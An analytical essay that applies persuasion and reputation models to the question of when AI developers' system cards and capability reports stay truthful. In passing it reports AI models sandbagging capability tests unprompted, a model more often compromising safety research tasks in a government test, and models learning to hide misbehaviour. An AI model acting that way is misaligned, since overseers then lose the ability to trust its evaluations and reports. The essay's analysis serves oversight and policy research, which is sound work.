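# Whether reputation keeps AI developers' capability reports truthful when only some false reports are punished

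## What developers report, and why a report might be believed

A capability report is an AI developer's statement about what one of its models can do or how dangerous it is. The best-known kind is the system card, also called a model card or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of three such documents, describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing for newly deployed models. Risk reports, in which a developer assesses all its models together, are also capability reports, as are benchmark scores in launch announcements.

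Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one language model, shows the range of capabilities that developers report on. Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concludes, with some stated uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The card also reports record scores on several outside benchmarks. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

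*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the safeguards a developer promises exist. In economic terms, the developer is the sender, and whoever acts on the report (a customer, a company that builds the model into its own product, or a regulator) is the receiver.

A developer that misreports today will also have to ask much the same audience to believe it again within weeks. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release, and in 2026 it produced five in under four months. The first of these, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is dated 9 June. Cards followed for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by 2 October Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) linked to another, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI keeps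 a running list of system cards on its *Deployment safety* page, with addenda for updates to models already on sale.

### Two directions of misreporting

A developer can gain by understating a dangerous capability, because a regulator or the developer's own safety policy may block the release of a model that crosses some threshold. One way is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a capability test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people often think of sandbagging as a developer's way to get a better result from an outside evaluator, but that a model can also do it unprompted. The developer may then pass on a false result in good faith.

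A developer can also gain by overstating a useful capability, since customers pay for useful models.

These motives conflict when one ability is both useful and dangerous. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI could not have done while hiding the danger.

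A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise its capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from that remark and models a laboratory that holds verifiable evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing helps defenders, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratories with the most valuable leads have the most to lose when rivals speed up, so if warnings have that effect, these laboratories withhold their findings more often than others do. If Ding is right, developers have a reason to keep quiet about danger even where no regulator could stop a release.

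The two directions also differ in how easily an outsider can check the claim. A customer who doubts that a model writes good code can try it, and Anthropic says that customers with early access to Fable 5 ran their own tests. Hardly anyone can test the claim that a model gives little help to a weapon-maker. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible. One of their examples is the statement that outside testers found no increase in weapons risk above a threshold. They write that developers almost never publish the testing protocol or the reasons for the threshold. Some of this secrecy has a reasonable justification, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that details of danger tests could help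 malicious users.

Ordinary benchmark scores are also harder to check than they look. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 213 published results for OpenAI's older model GPT-5 and found that 95% omitted the temperature, which controls how random the output is, the limit on output length, or both. Both settings are needed to rerun the test. Most of those results came from parties other than OpenAI, so the omissions are not specific to developers, but they still give a developer room to exaggerate. Three organisations' published scores on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, so a developer who wants to exaggerate may not need to invent a score.

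A report can also be false without being dishonest. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health evaluations nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the tests. Nothing suggests that anyone lied. Dishonest reporting does not always involve a false statement, either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, points to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published that result, but Simula complains that it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. A penalty for false statements would not cover a true result presented in this way.

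### Why a single report carries no weight

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. The same worry also has a purely logical version that does not depend on anyone's track record.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 0.3 probability of being safe, and will approve it only if that probability rises to 0.5 or more. The developer knows whether the model is safe and wants approval either way. It sends the regulator one message of the kind economists call cheap talk, which is free to send, binds nobody and includes no proof.

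If the regulator took the word "safe" at face value, a developer with an unsafe model would say "safe" too. The regulator would hear the same word in both cases, so its belief that the model is safe would stay at 0.3 and it would refuse approval. Better wording would not help, because developers with unsafe models would copy any wording that won approval. Developers with safe models lose too, since in three cases out of ten the regulator refuses a model it would have approved had it known the model was safe.

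Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates how much, using the standard model by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In that model, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's action to be slightly higher than the number warrants. A sender that wants the action 0.01 higher can credibly tell the receiver which of seven ranges the number falls in. A sender that wants it 0.12 higher can credibly distinguish only two ranges, below 0.26 and above 0.26. A developer that wants approval whatever the facts has no such overlap with the receiver.

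### A developer that can bind itself

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, changed one assumption and reached a surprisingly different result. Their sender chooses a reporting policy, a rule for what to report in each state of the world, before learning the actual state. The receiver knows the rule, and the sender cannot depart from it afterwards. This ability to bind oneself in advance is called commitment.

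Their own example has a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the numbers fit a release decision just as well. As before, the model is safe with probability 0.3 and the regulator approves at a belief of 0.5 or more. The developer commits to the following policy:

- If the model is safe, report "safe" every time.
- If the model is unsafe, report "safe" with probability 3/7 and "unsafe" with probability 4/7.

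The regulator knows all of this, including the 3/7. When it hears "safe", Bayes's rule gives its new belief:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{report "safe"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.3} = 0.5$$

That just reaches the threshold, so the regulator approves. The developer reports "safe" with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so it wins approval 60% of the time. It would have won approval 30% of the time with complete honesty and never with cheap talk.

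Suppose that thirty of a hundred models are safe and seventy are unsafe. The developer calls all the safe models safe, along with thirty of the unsafe ones. The regulator approves these sixty models, knowing that half of them are unsafe.

The developer can lie about at most 3/7 of its unsafe models and still win approval. If it reports "safe" on a fraction $p$ of its unsafe models, the regulator's belief on hearing "safe" is $0.3/(0.3 + 0.7p)$, which falls as $p$ rises and reaches the threshold of 0.5 at $p = 3/7$. In general, with a starting belief $\mu$ and a higher threshold $t$, the developer's best policy wins approval with probability $\mu/t$. If the regulator needed to be 90% sure, it would approve only one model in three, and the developer could lie about only one unsafe model in twenty-one.

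Suppose the regulator gets one point for each correct decision, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow. If it ignored the developer and refused every model, it would be right about the seventy unsafe ones. If it follows the developer's reports, it correctly approves thirty safe models and correctly refuses forty unsafe ones, which also earns seventy points. The regulator therefore gains nothing from these reports. With truthful reports, it would have been right about all hundred models.

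In this example, the regulator reasons perfectly and is correct to act on the report, even though half of the reassuring reports are false. Regulators' and customers' willingness to rely on system cards is therefore poor evidence that the cards are accurate.

The prosecutor in the original example never lies. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. A developer can do the same by choosing a set of evaluations that every safe model and three in seven unsafe models pass, then publishing the results faithfully. The mathematics is identical, and every sentence in the report is true. A developer that runs most of its own evaluations has considerable freedom to do this.

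Either way, the scheme requires commitment. Once the developer knows that its model is unsafe, it would rather say "safe" for certain than with probability 3/7. In the other version, it would rather swap in an easier test. If the regulator suspects this, its belief drops back to 0.3 and the report is cheap talk again. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) work through the same numbers for a seller of used cars and point out that outsiders often cannot monitor whether a sender sticks to its policy. Outsiders can often see the overall tally of messages, however, such as the share of A grades that a university gives.

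Lin and Liu therefore let the sender misreport individual cases as long as each report appears as often as promised. This limit is enough to make the policy credible if the sender values every approval equally, whatever the truth, because swapping a true "safe" for a false one leaves the number of approvals unchanged. Outsiders would eventually notice if a developer promised to call 60% of its models safe and then called all of them safe. But they would need many reports to judge whether the share matched the promise, and a developer with only five cards provides too little evidence.

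### Reputation in place of commitment

Reputation is what receivers expect of a sender's next report, given how its earlier ones turned out. A developer with a good reputation gains customers, the benefit of the doubt from regulators, and access to marketplaces. No contract stops the developer from lying, but a lie today risks everything it would later earn from being believed, so reputation could take the place of a binding commitment to tell the truth.

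Someone must be able to take the deposit away. Sometimes the receivers do this themselves when they stop listening to the sender. A platform can also do it, as a third party that observes outcomes and controls the sender's access. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) models a platform that demands truth on only some signals. Whether the threat of losing the deposit is strong enough to keep the sender honest depends on five quantities.

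1. The gain from the lie. This is what the sender earns by misreporting today, over and above what the truth would have earned it. For a developer it might be a whole product launch.
2. The detection probability, $q$: the chance that a lie which the receiver acted on is found out. The condition about acting matters, because if the regulator refuses the model anyway, it never goes on sale and nobody sees how it would have behaved. Buyers may discover an inflated coding score within days. An understated weapons risk could stay hidden for years, or come to light only through a disaster.
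3. The size of the loss. With its standing intact, the sender expects to earn some average amount per period, the continuation value $V$. Without it, the sender falls back on an outside option, $\bar{u}$. The gap between them is what it stands to lose each period. A developer whose customers would stay regardless has a high outside option and little to fear.
4. The sender's patience. The discount factor, $\delta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the sender values the next period relative to this one. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a dollar next period counts as 90 cents today and a dollar the period after as 81 cents. A dollar every period for ever, starting with the next, is then worth $\delta/(1-\delta)$, or nine dollars. At $\delta = 0.5$ the same endless stream is worth a single dollar. Frequent releases push $\delta$ up, since the next period arrives sooner. A developer that expects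 the coming year to decide the whole race, or that is about to run out of money, has a low $\delta$ however often it publishes.
5. Which reports are covered. On a covered report the platform demands the truth and punishes a detected lie. On an uncovered report, a lie costs the sender no standing even if everyone learns of it. A law can draw the same sort of line, as California's does around false statements about catastrophic risk.

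A scheme of demands and punishments is incentive-compatible if the sender does best by telling the truth wherever the scheme demands it. This is weaker than honesty in every report, because it requires nothing of reports the scheme doesn't cover.

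## A platform that demands the truth on some signals only

Arieli and colleagues had marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay in mind. Their sender is a seller that knows whether its product is good, and the receivers are buyers who must decide whether to trust its recommendation. A platform between them knows what kind of buyer has arrived, chooses how much of this to tell the sender, and can remove the sender. A first version of the model appeared in 2023, and *Games and Economic Behavior* published the final version in 2024.

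Reputation doesn't replace commitment in this model. The sender still commits to a policy that buyers know, as in Bayesian persuasion, and the fear of losing its standing only limits how often lying pays. (James Best and Daniel Quigley drop the commitment assumption in *Persuasion for the long run*, where a public record of past accuracy is the sender's only source of credibility.)

### The order of play

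The product is good with probability $\mu$. The sender earns 1 for every sale, whatever the product's quality. A buyer gains $\theta$ from a good product, loses 1 on a bad one and gets 0 by not buying. Buyers differ in $\theta$, and those with a low $\theta$ are hard to persuade because their gain from a good product does little to offset the risk of a bad one.

The sender always recommends a good product, so its policy comes down to $p$, the probability that it recommends a bad one. A buyer who follows the recommendation expects to gain $\mu\theta$ from good products and to lose $(1-\mu)p$ on bad ones. The buyer therefore follows it only if

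$$p \le \frac{\mu\theta}{1-\mu}$$

Arieli and colleagues call the right-hand side the buyer's persuasion threshold. When $\mu = 0.5$, it equals $\theta$. A buyer with $\theta = 0.1$ tolerates a sender that recommends one in ten bad products, and a buyer with $\theta = 0.7$ tolerates one that recommends seven in ten. A hospital choosing an AI model might resemble the first buyer, and a start-up in a hurry might resemble the second.

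The game then runs as follows.

1. The platform announces how it will describe buyers to the sender. Each possible description is a signal. It also names the signals on which it demands the truth.
2. The sender announces how often it will recommend a bad product after each signal.
3. A buyer arrives. The platform sees the buyer's type and sends the sender a signal about it.
4. The sender learns whether the product is good and makes its recommendation.
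5. The buyer, who cares only about this one purchase, takes the product or leaves it.
6. The platform sees whether the buyer ended up with a bad product. If so, and if it had demanded the truth on that signal, the sender loses its standing for ever and earns $\bar{u}$ in every later period.

The first two steps happen once, and the other four repeat without end.

Since the signals describe the audience, whether a report is covered depends on the kind of buyer or decision, not on how the developer words it. The report "This model is safe" can be covered when the platform has told the developer that a hospital is asking, but uncovered when it has said that a start-up is.

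### When the truth pays

Suppose the platform has just sent a signal on which it demands the truth. Every period is like the last, so we only need to check whether the sender would gain by lying once and then telling the truth again.

Let $V$ be what the sender earns per period, on average, if it tells the truth on covered signals and lies as profitably as it can on the others. Let $F$ be the share of the current audience that would still buy if the sender lied with probability $p$. Today's earnings get a weight of $1-\delta$ and the future a weight of $\delta$, so that an endless stream of 1 per period is worth exactly 1. Telling the truth is then worth

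$$(1-\delta)\mu + \delta V$$

and lying with probability $p$ is worth

$$(1-\delta)F\big(\mu + (1-\mu)p\big) + \delta\big[V - (1-\mu)Fp\,(V-\bar{u})\big]$$

The sender loses its standing only if the product is bad, it recommends the product anyway and the buyer takes it. The probability of all three is $(1-\mu)Fp$. Truth is at least as good as the lie when

$$\delta(1-\mu)Fp\,(V-\bar{u}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\big[(1-\mu)Fp - \mu(1-F)\big]$$

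The left side is the reputation that the sender expects to lose, and the right side is the extra sales of bad products minus the sales of good products lost to buyers who now ignore its reports.

A sender that lies will lie as much as some type of buyer tolerates, so $p = \mu\theta/(1-\mu)$, where $\theta$ belongs to the most sceptical buyer it still wants to keep. Putting this in and dividing through gives the paper's truth-telling condition, its Lemma 1:

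$$V - \bar{u} \;\ge\; \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{1-F}{F\theta}\right)$$

The inequality has to hold for every type of buyer that the sender might aim at. The hardest case is always $F = 1$, where the sender lies so little that nobody stops listening. The bracket is then 1, and the whole condition shrinks to

$$V - \bar{u} \ge \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{1}{1 + V - \bar{u}}$$

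$\mu$ and $\theta$ enter the comparison only through $V$, because every successful lie brings in one sale today and lowers the sender's payoff by $V-\bar{u}$ in each later period. A sender that lies twice as often doubles both its gain and its risk, so the comparison stays the same.

The paper's numerical example has $\mu = 0.5$, two types of buyer with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.7$, and an outside option of $\bar{u} = 0.1$. A sender that tells everyone the truth sells only its good products, so $V = 0.5$ and $\delta$ must be at least $1/1.4$, or about 0.714. If a dollar next period is worth 71 cents or less to the sender today, the platform can't get the truth on every signal. If the outside option were 0.4, $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.909, and if it were 0.5 or more, no amount of patience would be enough.

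### Missed lies and false accusations

So far we have assumed that the platform notices every bad product that anyone buys. In a footnote, Arieli and colleagues remark that the feedback could instead be correct only with some known probability, and that the analysis can be adapted by including that probability in the chance of losing standing, but they don't work this out. The results below follow from that footnote and are not in the paper.

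Take the simplest case first. The platform catches a lie that a buyer acted on with probability $q$, and it never accuses an honest sender. A lying sender now loses its standing with probability $q(1-\mu)Fp$, so the right-hand side of the condition is divided by $q$:

$$V - \bar{u} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(1 - \frac{1-F}{F\theta}\right)$$

The table shows the lowest $\delta$ at which the sender in the paper's example tells everyone the truth. The last column converts that value for a developer that reports once a month, slightly less often than Anthropic did in the summer of 2026.

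| Detection probability $q$ | Lowest $\delta$ from one report to the next | What a dollar a year away must be worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 2 cents |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 62 cents |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 95 cents |

If buyers catch every lie, even a very impatient developer stays honest, because a lie would start to hurt it with the next report, a month later. If they catch one lie in ten, a developer must care about next year to stay honest, but most companies do. If they catch one in a hundred, a company that discounts the future at 10% a year (valuing next year's dollar at 91 cents) does better by lying. Inflated coding scores probably belong near the top of this table, where buyers catch most lies, and understated weapons risks near the bottom, where they catch few.

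The footnote itself describes a different kind of noise, in which the feedback can be wrong in either direction. The platform then sometimes expels a sender that told the truth, and this does far more damage than a missed lie. If it wrongly expels an honest sender with probability $f$ in each period, the condition for truth on every signal becomes

$$\delta\,\big[\,1 - f + (q-f)(\mu-\bar{u})\,\big] \ge 1$$

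The sender in the example needs a $\delta$ of about 0.975 when $q = 0.1$ and $f = 0.01$. If $f$ rises to 0.03, the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1. Even an honest sender can then expect to lose its standing eventually, so it has little reason to protect it, and more patience doesn't help. If the feedback is equally unreliable in both directions, it must be right at least 78% of the time for any sender to tell everyone the truth.

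An AI developer can lose standing without having lied. In its October 2026 share-sale filing, quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that its reputation could suffer if its models develop faster than its safety measures. It also treats a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI as a risk to itself. If the public blames all developers for one developer's accident, the others are harmed as if they had been falsely accused.

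The obvious remedy is for the platform to tolerate some complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote the product listings and the platform saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. A flat penalty strong enough to deter liars cost honest sellers 9% of their sales. When the platform ignored complaints up to roughly the rate an honest seller would attract, honest sellers lost nothing. A perfectly rational liar could still fabricate just enough to stay within that allowance, but this did little harm unless the complaints were almost pure noise.

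Yang and colleagues also drop the assumption that $q$ is the same for everyone. In their marketplace, buyers scrutinise a trusted seller's claims less, so the chance of a complaint falls as the seller's reputation rises. Under a flat penalty, the expected penalty per lie would be about 4.6 times as large for the least trusted sellers as for the most trusted. That figure comes from a curve they assumed, because the platform can't measure how many misled buyers kept quiet. Still, the chance of a complaint seems likely to fall with reputation for AI developers too, since few customers will rerun the tests of a company known for careful testing.

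Reputation can partly make up for limited detection. *AME* (2026) simulates a market for contributors to generative AI in which audits cover 10% of cases. Adding a reputation system was as effective as raising the audit rate to about 14%. That improvement is useful, but it would not be enough to fix a scheme that catches one lie in a hundred.

### Why uncovered reports can support covered ones

It seems natural that a platform that lets some lies go would get less honesty everywhere. In this model the opposite can happen.

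Suppose that the two types of buyer are equally common. The platform demands the truth in half of all periods, picked at random, so that its signal tells the sender nothing about who is asking. In the covered half the sender earns 0.5 per period. In the other half it has two ways to lie:

- It can recommend one bad product in ten. Both types keep buying, and it earns $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$.
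- It can recommend seven bad products in ten. Only the easy half of the audience keeps buying, and it earns half of 0.85, which is 0.425.

The developer does better with the first, so its average over all periods is $V = 0.525$. It tells the truth on covered signals if $\delta$ is at least $1/1.425$, or about 0.702. When the platform covered everything, the threshold was 0.714.

The drop is small, but the reason for it applies generally. The sender can profit from permitted lies only while it keeps its standing, so it has more to lose from a forbidden lie. Economists call income above what one could earn elsewhere a rent, and other designs create rents deliberately. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) does so with reputation tiers, moving a provider that misbehaves to a lower tier.

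Buyers do worse under this arrangement than if the sender always told the truth. In the example, they gain an average of 0.2 per period if the sender is always truthful, 0.175 if the platform covers half the periods and 0.15 if it covers none. They do fairly well even with no coverage, because the sender limits its lying to what hard-to-persuade buyers will tolerate, and the other buyers benefit from that scepticism.

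Reputation also has a limited effect in this example. As long as everybody buys, the sender and the buyers share a fixed total of 0.7 per period, so any extra profit for the sender is a loss to the buyers. If $\delta$ is below about 0.690, the platform could secure honest reports on the covered signals only by letting the sender earn more than 0.55 overall. Buyers would then get less than the 0.15 they get with no demands, so the platform does better to demand nothing. Partial coverage is the best choice only in the narrow range of $\delta$ between 0.690 and 0.714.

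Permitted lies strengthen honesty elsewhere only if a sender that loses its standing also loses its uncovered income. A developer caught understating a danger might lose its government contracts but keep selling chatbots with inflated claims. If an expelled sender still earns 0.55 in the uncovered half of periods and drops to 0.1 only in the covered half, its outside option is 0.325, the gap between $V$ and $\bar{u}$ falls to 0.2, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.833.

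### Choosing which audiences to protect

A platform that can't get the truth on every signal has to decide which signals to demand it on. The main result of Arieli and colleagues, Theorem 3, is that at least one of the best policies for buyers treats the uncovered audience exactly as a platform with no power to punish would. The platform can therefore find such a policy in two steps.

First, the platform divides buyers into a covered group and an uncovered one. It chooses each group's size and which types go into it so that the sender earns as little as possible while still preferring the truth on the covered group. Second, it splits the uncovered group further, using an algorithm that Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris devised for dividing consumers into markets with different prices. This makes buyers better off without changing what the sender earns, so the incentives from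 the first step stay intact.

This works even without a threat. Suppose that of 100 buyers, 30 are hard to persuade and 70 are easy. A sender that knows only these proportions does best to give up on persuading the hard ones and recommend seven in ten of the bad products. It earns 0.595 per buyer, and the buyers gain nothing on average. Now suppose the platform tells the sender whether each buyer is in a mixed group of all 30 hard buyers and 55 easy ones, or in a second group of the remaining 15 easy ones.

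The sender earns 0.55 per buyer in the mixed group whether it gives up on the sceptics or keeps them, and the model assumes that it keeps them when there is a tie. So it recommends one bad product in ten to the 85 buyers in that group and seven in ten to the other 15. It still earns 0.595 per buyer overall, but the buyers now gain 0.165 on average. The platform achieved this only by controlling what the sender knew about its audience.

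A public system card has some of the same effect, because the developer has to satisfy both the sceptical regulator and the eager customer with one document. Private briefings would let it tell each of them as much as they would believe. The protection fails if the sceptics are so few that the developer loses little by ignoring them.

The first step is hard to solve with algebra even for two types of buyer, so Arieli and colleagues searched the possible splits by computer for populations with 30%, 50% and 70% hard-to-persuade buyers. In each case, the sender earned less as it became more patient, because the platform could demand more of it. Its earnings reached a minimum of 0.5, where every buyer got the truth. As the sender became less patient, the covered group tended to fill with hard-to-persuade buyers, so the easily persuaded got most of the lies. Arieli and colleagues treat this as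 a fairness problem because the scheme helps buyers on average but not equally.

The tilt towards hard-to-persuade buyers in that last finding may come partly from how the search broke ties. The truth-telling condition depends only on the sender's overall earnings, and different covered groups can produce the same earnings. With equal numbers of both types and $\delta = 0.7$, the platform needs to cover about 43% of buyers. It can draw them evenly from both types, take two-thirds of them from the hard-to-persuade, or choose only easy-to-persuade buyers. In all three cases the sender earns 0.529, buyers gain 0.171 on average and the sender tells the truth where the platform demands it. The search had to return one of these tied answers, but a platform that cared about fairness could choose another.

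### From a marketplace to an AI developer

Most of the parts carry over easily to AI. The product is a model, "good" means safe or as capable as advertised, and the recommendation is the capability report. The parameter $\theta$ measures how much a customer or regulator would gain from a good model compared with the harm from a bad one.

Coverage in the model corresponds less closely to real rules, which usually cover a subject, such as catastrophic risk, and apply whoever is reading. The truth-telling condition still applies under such rules, since it depends only on what the sender gains from a lie and what it loses if caught. Theorem 3 does not, because it is about dividing up an audience. A developer can also argue about whether a given statement falls under a rule that covers a subject, which the sender in the model cannot do.

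The platform in the model learns right after each sale whether the buyer got a bad product. If reports were instead monthly and every lie were discovered, but only after a year, the lowest $\delta$ for universal truth in the paper's example would rise from 0.714 to about 0.9. Someone also has to collect the outcomes, and according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), a paper on how penalties can teach AI systems to hide misbehaviour, no existing body seems to have both the access and the mandate to receive reports of every type of incident from all developers. Outside audits could shorten the wait, because the auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would have secure access to non-public information and could check a safety claim before anyone came to harm.

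A platform also has to be able to exclude the sender, and the European Commission comes closest to having that power. Under the EU's AI Act, as quoted on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the most extreme measure available. It is still much milder than the punishment in the theoretical model, because the developer may go on selling its other AI models. The Commission can act on a breach of the Act's obligations or a serious risk, and a false report counts only so far as it is part of one of these. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make that promise binding and close the matter.

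Arieli and colleagues assume that the platform commits to carrying out its threat to remove a sender, even though buyers get nothing once the sender has gone. This is plausible for a marketplace with thousands of sellers, but a cloud company that dropped one of the three or four leading AI developers would hurt its own customers and revenue, and the developer knows it. The model also assumes that the platform considers only its buyers when it sets the rules, while real marketplaces take a cut of each sale. In *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) study for-profit institutions that broadcast sellers' reputations. As the title suggests, the institution's own conduct is part of the problem.

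The model draws product quality independently in each period, but a developer's successive AI models share training methods, safeguards and test suites, so a flaw hidden in one report is probably still there in the next AI model. An honest second report could expose the first as false, which gives a developer that has lied once another reason to keep lying. The condition above understates the temptation to lie because it covers only a single lie followed by a return to the truth. On the other hand, each new AI model gives outsiders another chance to find the flaw.

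In the model, an honest sender loses only the sale it gives up. Ding points to a further loss, since an honest warning can reveal to a rival that the developer is ahead. Suppose that each time a developer admits a model is unsafe, it also loses the equivalent of half a sale. In the paper's example, a lie then gains 1.5 instead of 1, the value of an honest career falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the lowest $\delta$ rises from 0.714 to 0.909. If the further loss reaches 0.8 of a sale, honest reporting earns no more than the outside option, and no threat of exclusion can sustain it. Ding finds that a confidential channel for some warnings can sharply reduce the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up. A platform that received reports in confidence might therefore get more truthful reports with the same punishments.

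### A release that decides everything

The model also assumes that the stakes are the same in every period and that reputation is worth as much in the hundredth period as in the first. Many people in AI don't expect such stability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Even the most aggressive model behind their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, had given a probability below 4% to the speed-up that they now think has happened.

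A developer that believes such a forecast may think that one coming release will decide the race. This belief could weaken its honesty in two separate ways.

The release may be worth more than the others. In the paper's example, with $\delta = 0.95$ and perfect detection, a sender that loses its standing gives up the equivalent of 7.6 ordinary sales. It will therefore tell the truth about a release worth five ordinary ones but lie about one worth ten. If the platform catches only one lie in ten, the expected loss from lying falls to 0.76 of an ordinary sale, and the sender lies even about ordinary releases.

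Reputation may also stop mattering after one developer wins, because the winner no longer needs anyone's trust or the losers have gone out of business. If this could happen before the next report, the sender's effective patience is $\delta$ times the chance that it doesn't. At $\delta = 0.95$ and with perfect detection, truth on every signal breaks down once the chance of such an end passes about 25% per period. A developer that reports monthly would have to expect the end very soon to reach that threshold, but for one with a single major release a year, a 25% chance is well within the range that some forecasters now give.

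In the paper's example with $\delta = 0.95$, a sender with commitment lies in the last three periods and tells the truth in all the earlier ones, even when everyone knows which release will be the last. Its standing still has value in the final period because buyers follow a sender that has bound itself to recommend only one bad product in ten. That value is 0.45, the difference between earning 0.55 on the platform and 0.1 outside it. The future standing at risk is worth 0.43 with one period to go after the current one, 0.81 with two and 1.16 with three, while a successful lie is worth 1. Without commitment, the sender would have no reason to be honest in the final period, so nobody would buy and its standing would be worthless then. It would therefore have no reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the first.

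Suppose the last release is worth ten ordinary ones, both on the platform and off it. One period before the end, the standing that the sender would risk by lying is worth about 4.3, far more than it would gain from the lie. So the sender tells the truth until the last release in order to reach it with its standing intact, and then lies. Receivers can therefore learn very little from a spotless record up to that point about whether the most important report is true.

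The harm from the last lie depends on whether receivers expect it. In the model, they know the policy, so they expect the sender to recommend one bad product in ten, and they are no worse off than if they had ignored the sender. A real developer has published no such policy, so customers and regulators who judged its decisive report by its earlier ones would believe it completely.

However, a developer may have a reason to be truthful that the sender in the model lacks. The sender earns its 1 whether the product is good or bad, and shares none of the buyer's gains or losses. A developer that feared its decisive AI model might escape control, or ruin the company along with everyone else, would want to know the truth and might want regulators to know it too. This motive doesn't depend on reputation, but it is weakest in a developer that has convinced itself the AI model is safe.

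## A public score that records only the lies that are caught

Few bodies could expel a leading AI developer from its market. Most reputations work more gradually. A discovered lie makes people trust the next report somewhat less, and later honesty repairs the damage. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models this kind of reputation. The sender has a public score between 0 and 1, which buyers read as the share of its bad products that it admits are bad. Nobody can remove the sender. Buyers see only its latest report and its score, and never learn its reporting policy.

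The paper's example is a seller of refurbished phones who knows which ones have hidden water damage. Some buyers never notice the damage, and others notice but don't report it, so the score leaves out some of the seller's lies.

### How the score moves

In each period the product is good with probability $\mu$, and the sender always reports a good product truthfully. When the product is bad, the sender lies with probability $u$. The platform catches each lie with probability $\gamma$. This probability differs slightly from the detection probability $q$ used so far, because an audit or inspection can catch a lie that no buyer acted on.

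The score $r$ then changes according to the rule

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,r_t + \rho\,\lambda_t$$

where $\rho$ is the speed of adjustment and $\lambda_t$ depends on what happened:

- If the sender admits that a product is bad, $\lambda_t = 1$ and the score rises.
- If the platform catches a lie, $\lambda_t = 0$ and the score falls.
- Otherwise $\lambda_t = r_t$ and the score stays where it is. This happens with every good product and every undetected lie.

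With $\rho = 0.05$, a detected lie lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.76, and the sender needs four honest admissions to get back above 0.8.

If the sender always lies at the same rate, the score settles where the expected rises and falls cancel out. When the product is bad, the score rises by $\rho(1-r)$ with probability $1-u$ and falls by $\rho r$ with probability $\gamma u$. Setting the two equal gives

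$$(1-u)(1-r) = \gamma u r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{1-u}{1-u+\gamma u}$$

which is the resting level in the paper's Lemma 1.

Suppose a sender lies about half of its bad products and the platform catches a fifth of those lies. Out of 100 bad products, the sender admits to 50 and lies about 50, and the platform catches 10 of the lies. The record then contains 50 honest reports and 10 lies, so the score is 50/60, or about 0.83, although the sender was honest about only half of its bad products.

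Arcaklioglu and Eksin call this gap the credibility premium. It is zero if the platform catches every lie and can be very large if the platform catches few. At $\gamma = 0.01$, a sender that lies about ten in eleven bad products has a score of 0.91. Buyers would take that score to mean that the sender admits to ten in eleven bad products.

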